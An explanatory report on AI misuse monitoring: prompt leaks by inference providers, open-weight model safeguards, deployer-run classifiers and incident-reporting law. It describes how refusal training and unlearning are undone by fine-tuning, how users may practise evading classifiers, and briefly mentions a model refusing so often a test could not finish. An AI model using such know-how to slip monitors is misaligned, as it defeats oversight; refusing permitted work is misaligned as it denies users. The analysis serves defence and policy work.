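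Other leaks didn't require a break-in. On one marketplace, which sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers turned on logging and read the requests they received. Some of them appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections, who typed the planted passwords by hand. One router was quietly forwarding part of its traffic to this marketplace. In another case, a planted link appeared in a company chat 24 days after the request, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

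The study shows at least three ways in which a promise of zero retention can fail to protect a customer:

- **A thief can copy prompts as they arrive.** The provider may then keep its promise to the letter, because it never stored anything. In two of the three breaches, the stolen requests included some with a zero-retention label. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote.
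- **The label may bind only the first company.** The customer has an agreement with the router, but every later company on the route can read the whole prompt and the answer.
- **A company may not follow the label.** One Chinese AI lab's system visited planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those labelled for zero retention or no data collection.

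Dragos didn't name the lab. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, published an explanation of similar behaviour on 24 November, according to the Chinese-language news summary *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in a log and automatically visited some of them, even when the requests carried a zero-retention label. It said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders, and it switched the system off on the routes it had identified. If that account is right, the security monitoring broke the privacy promise. A bank that agrees to both monitoring and zero retention should ask how its provider prevents the monitoring from undermining zero retention.

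Companies sometimes keep more data than customers expect, for ordinary reasons. Together AI, which runs open models for other businesses, had stored samples of customers' prompts from software testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents mistakenly published a password to the private store. An intruder downloaded the samples, which included five of the secrets the researchers had planted.

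Use of the bait is strong evidence of a breach, because nobody has an innocent reason to log in with a key that appeared once, in a private prompt. Unused bait is much weaker evidence that a provider was secure, because a thief could copy a prompt without using the key or the link and leave no trace. Three is therefore the minimum number of breached providers.

The study doesn't give a failure rate for the industry, and it offers little information about banks that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Dragos considers buying directly safer, although one large American provider also visited a planted link more than two months after the request.

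Bait can at least produce consequences without an inspection or anyone's permission. Three days after Dragos published its findings, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). Some of these removals were precautions. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter also promises to run similar tests continuously and to check whether providers are forwarding requests to third parties. It will have to keep changing the bait, because a thief who has read about the study may now avoid the Amazon keys.

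## Open-weight models: what can be seen when no provider is involved

Planted secrets can expose a provider that leaks data only if the prompts go to a provider. Suppose the bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. The three questions about a break-in then never leave the bank. The model's developer receives no logs and has no customer account to close.

Releasing a model's weights permanently limits what its developer can see and control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what the developer can no longer do: detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards on copies already downloaded, control who has access, or withdraw the model. In its own tests, AISI had two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, attack simulated company networks without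 using the developers' own services, so the developers presumably saw none of it.

A developer can publish a monitor along with the weights, but nobody has to run it. A closed model in a sealed enclave can be configured not to start without its monitor, whereas open weights will load into any compatible software. The same model can therefore be monitored in some deployments but not others. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, can check prompts on its own service, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that those checks don't apply when someone runs the weights on their own hardware.

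Large companies now have more open-weight models to choose from. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, its first, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and is meant for long tasks that it carries out by itself. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), businesses can run it on their own infrastructure.

### How far open models lag behind

Most estimates put the best open-weight models between four and ten months behind the best closed ones. If open-weight models were much weaker, it would matter less that nobody monitors their use.

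On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on hacking in October 2026. For abilities in general, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between January and May.

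*How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In July, a UK-US study gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 an overall hacking score of 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Closed models had improved unusually fast that spring. AISI says that in April two of them, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. It warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump. If open models stay six to seven months behind, they would reach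 that level around October or November 2026.

But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough, not the best one. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. This is strong evidence that someone could do serious damage with a model that no provider monitors.

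### A monitor that the deployer runs

The bank can still monitor its own use. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text for other systems. The bank writes a policy in ordinary language, such as "flag requests for help getting into a system without its owner's permission". The classifier reasons about whether a piece of text breaks the policy and then labels it, and the bank can read both the reasoning and the label.

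OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In one, the models had to apply several policies to each text and got credit only if every label was right. The other two used F1, a score that is high only if a classifier finds most of the harmful material and most of what it flags is harmful.

| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
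|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The 46.3% counts a text as correct only when the model gets every policy right, so its accuracy on a single policy is higher. If each text came with five policies and the errors were independent, a classifier that was right about 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right about 47% of the time (0.86⁵). OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy could be higher or lower than 86%. A free model that a bank can run itself did slightly better on this test than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger model.

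None of these tests resembles the bank's problem, because the classifier judged one text at a time. The bank could give it a week of conversations as a single text, but the published scores don't show how well that would work. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive enough that OpenAI screens its own traffic with smaller models first. The model's written reasoning may also include rules that aren't in the policy, so a reviewer shouldn't treat it as a reliable explanation.

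Newer tools work in much the same way. In August 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against plain-language rules. Mistral says it matches models seven times its size. That would make it cheaper to run on every prompt, but only a test on the same material would show whether it is more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

Outsiders see nothing from an open-weight classifier running on a bank's own machines unless the bank chooses to share something. The bank could write a policy that ignores hacking, run the classifier only on the marketing department, or delete the results. If an auditor does get the bank's logs and policy, open weights let the auditor run the same classifier and compare the labels. With a provider's secret monitor, the auditor would have to trust the provider's labels. But a dishonest employee can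 also download an open-weight classifier and practise evading it at home.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Users can leave out a separate monitor, so developers have tried to build protection into the model itself. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, try to remove a dangerous ability after training, or keep the relevant knowledge out of the training data.

**Refusal training** is the most common method and the weakest. It teaches a model to decline harmful requests but doesn't remove its ability to fulfil them, and further training can make the model comply again. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with extra defences, and found that every model's safeguards failed against at least one attack. Some developers seem to put little effort into training their models to refuse. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of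 the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by the non-profit SaferAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

**Removing an ability after training**, often called unlearning, would be better if it worked, because there would be nothing left to recover. Researchers have proposed many versions, but independent tests have usually undone them with a few hundred steps of further training or fewer. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried several methods at the AI company Reflection. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, such as geography and the programming language Perl, and found three problems:

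- **The knowledge was often still there.** Two models that refused all 159 direct geography questions could still usually recognise the right answer. When the answer was on a list of candidates, they picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model.
- **Removal damaged related skills.** In one set of runs, the researchers told the method to protect Bash, another programming language. All five runs harmed Bash before they had removed enough Perl.
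- **Careful removal didn't last.** Gentler edits did take away Perl without much other damage, but the models regained at least half of what they had lost from eight training examples.

Reflection, an AI company, concludes that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". It tested fairly small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the method might work better on larger ones. But Reflection would presumably like to have a working method, so its negative result is fairly convincing.

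#### Leaving the knowledge out

**Filtering the training data** has had the best results so far. In the main study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A program searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it labelled harmless. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

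They then tested the models on topics related to biological weapons, using multiple-choice questions that are not themselves dangerous. They had to drop many of the questions because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on these questions and about as well on everything else. Their scores stayed low through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had withstood.

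That is impressive, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a well-funded group could go on for much longer. Filtering also doesn't help if the user supplies the missing information, since the filtered models could answer questions about a scientific abstract included in the prompt. Adding a second defence reduced this problem, but no combination worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues fairly point out that someone who can already find the documents may not gain much from the model.

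Later studies have tried to make filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in, while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The model filtered by word scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

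The factor of 7,000 measures how little a model knows, which isn't the same as how hard it is to teach. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured the second of these. They filtered out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. Afterwards they counted how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. With about a billion parameters, the results were:

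- **Document filtering alone:** 0.10 million tokens
- **Token filtering:** 0.23 million tokens
- **Document filtering with suppression during training:** 2.09 million tokens

Suppression made the model about 20 times harder to teach than document filtering alone did. The factor was only 3 at the smallest size tested, so the method may work better on larger models. But the 2.09 million tokens needed to teach it are only about 0.01% of the model's training text, and a determined attacker could easily collect that much.

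These figures aren't comparable to the much larger 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* study. Glarou and Jaggi asked when a model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, which it might achieve partly by picking up the articles' style. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a model could answer questions about the content.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that the advantage measured for the *Deep Ignorance* models can disappear or reverse under a different attack. So the resistance to 10,000 steps is evidence about the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried, but it doesn't guarantee resistance to others.

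None of this would do much about the bank's three questions. The filtering studies dealt with biology and medicine, where a developer can remove specialised knowledge and still have a useful general model. Hacking depends on programming and ordinary security knowledge, which the bank's defenders need too, so a model that knew too little to plan a break-in would probably also be bad at preventing one.

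### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can't know what strangers will do to its model, but before release it can test the worst changes it can think of. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while it kept its other abilities. They also trained versions to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking.

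The biology version improved considerably. It beat o3, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On a set of outside tests, the two were about level. The hacking version hardly improved and never beat o3. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High", the level at which OpenAI considers a model's abilities a significant danger.

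The tests also showed the limits of light filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been filtered this way.

This kind of test is much more informative than counting how often the released model refuses, because it accounts for attackers removing the refusals. It can still underestimate the danger. Wallace and colleagues say that they had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and that adding back the filtered documents might have helped the attacker. The conclusion about hacking also soon became outdated, as little more than a year later an open-weight model was writing working attacks on Firefox.

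OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because, on most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the same level. This is a reasonable argument for a single release, but Wallace and colleagues themselves point out that if every developer adds only a little to what is already available, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking reckless. For instance, if each release were 10% more capable than the one before, eight releases would more than double the starting level (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

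### Who can still notice something

When the developer sees nothing, other companies and people may still see part of what happens.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company hosting the model | Prompts and answers as it processes them, plus the paying account | Anything the customer runs elsewhere |
| Cloud company renting out chips | Customer's identity, bills, running time and network traffic | Which model is running and what people ask it |
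| Chip supplier | Its direct buyers and the number of chips sold | Resales and all use |
| Model repository | Downloads, accounts and altered versions that people publish | Later copies and all use |
| Victim | The attack itself and any files left behind | Whether a model helped, and which one |
| Threat researcher | Similarities between attacks on different victims | Attacks that nobody reports, and misuse without a visible victim |

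A **host** is by far the best placed to see misuse. If the bank uses GLM-5.2 through a hosting company, that company is in the same position as any other provider. The host largely decides for itself whether to monitor its customers, as Amazon's exemption for the gpt-oss models shows. Customers who dislike a strict host can switch to another and keep using the same model. Anthropic can require monitoring wherever it sells Claude, but nobody can require it of every host of an open model.

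A **cloud company** that only rents out chips sees much less. It has business records like those Microsoft used to investigate the Israeli military unit, but these reveal little when someone asks a model only a few short questions. **Chip suppliers** see even less. Their sales records could help an inspector work out whether a company owns more hardware than it admits, but not what the hardware is used for.

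A **repository** is a website where people download models. Its operators could notice that someone has published a version of a model with the refusals removed, and take it down. However, download counts don't show whether a hobbyist used a model for an evening or a company used it for five years, and people can share copies without returning to the site.

Victims and threat researchers can see the results of misuse without the attacker's cooperation. They will probably notice ransomware no matter whose model wrote it. But they learn of the misuse late, and may be unable to tell an attack planned with a privately run model from one planned without any model. If the attacker used a model hosted by a provider, researchers can send the provider their evidence and ask it to find the account. With a privately run model there is no account to find, though police who seize the attacker's computer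 might recover the prompts.

How much of this view is lost depends on how much open-weight use is private, and larger models are harder to run privately. At one byte per parameter, Ergo's weights take up 1.1 terabytes, so storing them takes at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes more memory still. A bank can afford such hardware, but an individual would normally have to rent it or use a host. Even the developer may not have enough hardware to meet demand. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model. Releasing the weights lets other companies meet the demand.

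Hosts therefore probably see a good deal of what people do with the newest and largest open models. This visibility doesn't last, because smaller models catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best AI by a year or less. A capability that needs a rack of rented chips now may run on a home computer within a year, where hosts would not see it being used.

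### Is private use a benefit or a danger?

Defenders of open models think that much of this invisibility is good. AISI, which worries about misuse more than most, lists several advantages. Customers can run the models without sending data to a provider, adapt them to their own work, and rely on them without fearing that a provider will change or withdraw them. A law firm with a duty of secrecy can run a model on its own machines and keep client information from any provider, which customer-held records achieve only partly. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls safe open models public goods because they let many people work on AI development and safety, and let outsiders inspect how developers trained them.

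The objections to phone scanning would apply almost as strongly to a law requiring a monitor in every copy of an open-weight model. People use private models for drafts, health worries and half-formed thoughts, so the monitor would search something close to a diary without any reason to suspect the user. It would also work worse than Apple's scanner. An alert shown only to a home user would go to the suspect, and sending it to anyone else would be surveillance. A guilty person could also avoid the monitor by using one of the many copies without one. To prevent that, governments would have to control what software people may run on their own computers. On this view, the police should treat private models like other private tools, by investigating a suspect and getting a warrant.

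Opponents of open release accept most of this. They argue that if nobody can or should monitor a model after release, the last chance to prevent misuse is before release. A developer can hold a model back for six months and still publish it later, but can't take it back once it's published. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He also argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

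So the two sides agree on more than it seems. Someone can believe that private use of today's open models deserves strong protection and that some future model would be too dangerous to release. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models itself, holds roughly this position. It accepts that release is irreversible and proposes to open models in stages as defences improve. The two sides mainly disagree about how dangerous a model must be before it should not be released, and who has to show that a model is below that limit.

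Part of that dispute is about facts:

- **Do open models help attackers or defenders more?** Clem Delangue, who heads the model repository Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Papadatos considers the claim overstated. The Firefox result supports him to some extent, because the fixes already existed and the danger came from the delay in delivering them.
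- **How much does one more release add?** If a similar model is already available, holding back another one achieves little.
- **Will protections inside the weights improve?** If filtering worked for hacking as well as it seems to for biology, developers could safely release much more capable models.
- **How long is the lag, and do defenders use it?** Six months is valuable if hospitals and banks spend them fixing their systems with the help of the best closed models. Otherwise a delay only postpones the harm.

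Better evidence could in principle settle these questions, but not how much privacy is worth or how to weigh a small benefit to millions of people against a small chance of disaster. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth $10 billion, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The release is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of disaster by less than 1 percentage point. Two people who accept these values may still disagree about the facts, because one thinks the increase is 0.1 points and the other thinks it is 3. Two people who agree on 0.8 points may also disagree, because one of them thinks that freedom from a few companies' control is worth far more than the $10 billion suggests, or that nobody has the right to impose such a risk on others.

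The people best placed to answer the factual questions often work for firms that would profit from a particular answer. Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape", and OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models. Moonshot gains when other companies use their own chips to spread its model.

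## Who is legally bound to look, to keep records and to report

A bank that runs a model on its own servers may want to monitor it, but whether it has to is a legal question. Talk of a "duty to monitor AI" often runs together four separate duties:

- **Looking:** checking how people use a model.
- **Keeping records:** storing evidence that someone could examine later.
- **Reporting:** telling an authority about misuse or harm that one knows about.
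- **Allowing inspection:** letting an authority examine the model, the records or the machines.

A law can impose a duty to look, to keep records or to report without imposing the other two. The main AI laws in Europe and the US require developers to report serious incidents, but developers can report only the incidents they know about.

Suppose the person who asked the bank's three questions breaks into the other company and steals its customers' data. The bank's security team reads the alert, and by 1 March it knows that an employee used Claude for the attack. The bank dismisses the employee and tells nobody. Under the EU's code of practice, a provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. If the police trace the attack to Claude and tell Anthropic on 1 September, a report on 6 September is on time, although the bank has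 known for six months, and if the police never trace it, no report is due.

### The reporting rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider | Becoming aware that its model's involvement led to a serious incident | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office (part of the European Commission) and, where applicable, national authorities |
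| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Deployer | Identifying a serious incident | Immediately | Provider first, then the importer or distributor and national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
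| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developer | Determining, or having good reason to believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Online service provider | Actual knowledge of apparent abuse material | As soon as reasonably possible | NCMEC |

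### Europe's rules for developers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though the threshold is under review, as the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* explains. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

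Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove these duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk.

The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and most of the relevant providers have signed it. It comes close to imposing a duty to look, because signatories must carry out "post-market monitoring", which means gathering information about what a released model can do and what effects it has. But the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists logging and analysing a model's inputs and outputs as only one of eleven example methods. Others include collecting feedback from users and watching public forums and known malware for patterns of use.

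A provider could therefore argue that it complies without reading any customer's prompts. But if it builds the model into a product of its own, such as a chatbot, it has to monitor the model there, though the code doesn't specify how closely.

The code's rules on records have a similar gap. Signatories must keep the incident information they gather for at least five years, but they don't have to gather prompts. The recitals in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* warn that evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a provider learns of an incident, so providers need a way to track it beforehand. That is a good argument against plain zero data retention, but the code doesn't ban the practice.

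An incident report should include the inputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. If the bank holds the records, the provider may not have this information, but the code lets it send the report anyway and note what is missing.

### Europe's rules for customers

The AI Act requires a customer that uses a "high-risk" system to monitor it, keep any logs under the customer's control for at least six months, report serious incidents and cooperate with the authorities (European Commission, *Article 26*). The customer has all four duties only for high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

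None of this applies yet. An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

Even then, the rules probably won't cover the bank's three questions. A system that decides who gets a loan is high-risk, but a general assistant for staff doesn't become high-risk because someone asks it about break-ins. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, also requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so an attack that the bank stopped at the planning stage wouldn't count.

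One part of the high-risk rules would have helped in the example. Once a deployer reports an incident, the provider must report it to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, this period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider doesn't yet know about it. Under the code of practice, the time limit runs only from when the provider itself becomes aware.

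### California, New York and child-abuse reports

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither law covers a model trained with fewer, even if it is dangerous. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definition.

Both laws also define a critical safety incident very narrowly. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), harm from misuse generally qualifies only if an incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. For a cyberattack to qualify, the model must also have carried it out without meaningful human oversight. A few other events qualify with less harm, such as an injury caused by a stolen model. A repeat of the 2025 spying campaign that used Claude probably wouldn't qualify, because people directed it and the damage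 would be unlikely to reach $1 billion.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists the high threshold as one of the law's limitations and adds that it is unclear what will happen after a company files a report.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start once a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait until it is certain. The reports go to a department that also supervises banks, but the Act doesn't require banks to file any.

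Neither state directly orders developers to look at what customers do. But large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they identify incidents, and they must follow it. If a company promises in its framework to monitor for cyberattacks, that promise becomes legally binding. In New York, breaking it could cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A company can weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

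US law on child sexual abuse material is the clearest example of a duty to report without a duty to look. An online service that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to NCMEC and preserve what it reported for a year. Under the same section of the law, companies don't have to monitor their users or search for such material. Facebook's 20 million reports in a single year therefore depended largely on searches it chose to make. A similar law for AI would produce no reports from a company that ran its own model and never checked how people used it.

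### What officials can inspect

Inspection powers also apply mostly to the developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including their source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that a draft of the detailed rules also mentioned the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it.

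These powers would help officials test Claude at Anthropic, but they would be much less useful for finding out what happened at the bank, because Anthropic can't give officials access to storage or servers it doesn't control. New York's lawmakers considered independent audits of developers, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law left them out. Police can still get a warrant for any logs the bank has kept if they already suspect a crime.

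### Who would have to tell whom

The bank holds the records. Suppose the employee's break-in does $5 million of damage. The monitor alerts the bank, but the AI Act doesn't require the bank to tell anyone, because its staff assistant isn't a high-risk system. Anthropic would have to tell the AI Office about a serious breach if it knew, but the bank doesn't have to inform Anthropic. California and New York wouldn't require a report from anyone, because $5 million is far below their threshold.

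As a signatory to the code, Anthropic must check sources such as police and media reports for incidents, and must tell customers how to report them. But being told how to report an incident doesn't oblige the bank to report it.

OpenAI might know slightly more, because it receives the category and severity of each alert. The code also covers breaches that a provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" its model caused. In the earlier invented example, only one in twelve alerts marked "high" was true, so a label alone would hardly be enough for such a suspicion. If a newspaper then reported a break-in at a company that the bank does business with, OpenAI would have a better reason to ask questions. A provider that received no alerts could not connect them with the news, so it would be less likely to have anything to report. Laws that depend on what a provider knows can therefore reward it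 for designing a system that gives it less information.

**The bank runs an open-weight model.** The model's developer still has duties under the AI Act if the model has systemic risk and is on the European market, but it will probably learn of the attack from the news, if at all. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's governor accepted that when an outsider has modified a model, the developer's report may describe the limits of what the developer knows.

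The bank doesn't usually take over the developer's duties, either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify or fine-tune a model don't automatically take on all of a provider's obligations. So if the bank uses the model as an ordinary staff assistant, the AI Act doesn't require it to monitor or store the prompts, though financial rules may require it to keep some business communications.

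The company that the employee attacked might be the only one with a clear duty to report. European data protection law normally gives it 72 hours to tell the data protection authority that someone has stolen personal data. But the company can describe only what it found on its own systems, and it may not know that the attacker used an AI model.

### Laws that limit looking

Lawmakers can't fill these gaps just by ordering everyone to monitor everything. In the US, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting for their own reasons. If the government pushes a company to search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and throw out the evidence. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways, including tests that federal rules permitted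 but did not require, because the government had made clear that it wanted the tests and a share in the results.

This is probably one reason Congress left the search for abuse images to the companies. Anthropic's monitoring looks like a private search, because Anthropic chose it and negotiated it with customers. A law that made every provider scan prompts and send suspicious ones to the police would be much riskier for prosecutors.

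Courts also look at how much the company saw. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's email attachments to known abuse images, but nobody at Google had opened those files. A federal appeals court ruled that a government agent needed a warrant to open them. Other appeals courts have decided similar cases differently. The new AI systems are designed so that no employee of the provider reads the conversation. If OpenAI passed on an alert marked "cyber, high", the police would therefore probably need a warrant or the bank's cooperation to read the conversation that triggered it.

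**Data protection and employment law** restrict the bank as well as the state. European companies need a legal basis to process personal data, and may collect only what they need and keep it only as long as they need it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had read his private messages. It criticised the Romanian courts for not checking whether he had known about the monitoring in advance and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

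These rules allow a bank to look for cyberattacks, but they make it harder to store every prompt indefinitely. Data protection law can override even the six-month logging rule for high-risk systems. Reusing the misuse monitor to assess staff performance would also be risky under the AI Act, which lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. Once the postponed rules apply, the bank would have to tell the affected staff and their representatives before using such a system.

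**Professional and bank secrecy** limit who may see an alert. American lawyers generally must keep clients' information confidential, with narrow exceptions such as preventing a death. A law firm therefore can't just forward a flagged conversation about a client's hacking case. In Switzerland, a bank employee who reveals customers' data can go to prison. These rules still allow monitoring inside the firm, but they make it harder to bring in an outsider afterwards.

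### Should customers have to report serious misuse?

The obvious way to close the gap is to require the party that knows about misuse to report it. That rule would have required the bank to tell an authority about its employee's break-in in March, whether it was using Claude or an open-weight model on its own servers.

The Bank Secrecy Act already requires American banks to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, normally within 30 days of detecting them. Banks may not warn the suspect, and the law protects them from being sued for reporting. A reporting duty for AI could follow this model. It would help victims, who currently depend on the bank's goodwill for a warning, and it would give an honest security chief a legal duty to cite to a manager who wanted to keep quiet.

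A complicit customer won't report itself, but a duty to report would still give prosecutors another charge to bring if the truth came out. It could also encourage whistleblowers if the law protected them. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState.

**Too many reports** would be a more practical problem. In the earlier example, customers received about 10,000 false alerts and ten true ones. If they investigated carefully and reported only confirmed misuse, the authority would get about ten reports. But if they also reported 5% of the false alerts for fear of a fine, the authority would get about 500 false reports, and only one report in 51 would be true. American banks file millions of suspicious-transaction reports a year, partly because filing one is safer than explaining later why they didn't. An AI law could reduce false reports by requiring a report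 only when the company had confirmed an attack that harmed someone outside the company.

Opponents' best argument is that a duty to report **discourages monitoring**. A bank that doesn't monitor its open-weight model has nothing to report and breaks no rule. Suppose, as an invented example, that companies detect 100 serious cases a year, stop all of them, and report 20. A new law raises the share they report to 80%, but half the companies respond by switching off their monitors. The authority gets 40 reports instead of 20, but companies detect and stop only 50 attacks, and the other 50 go ahead.

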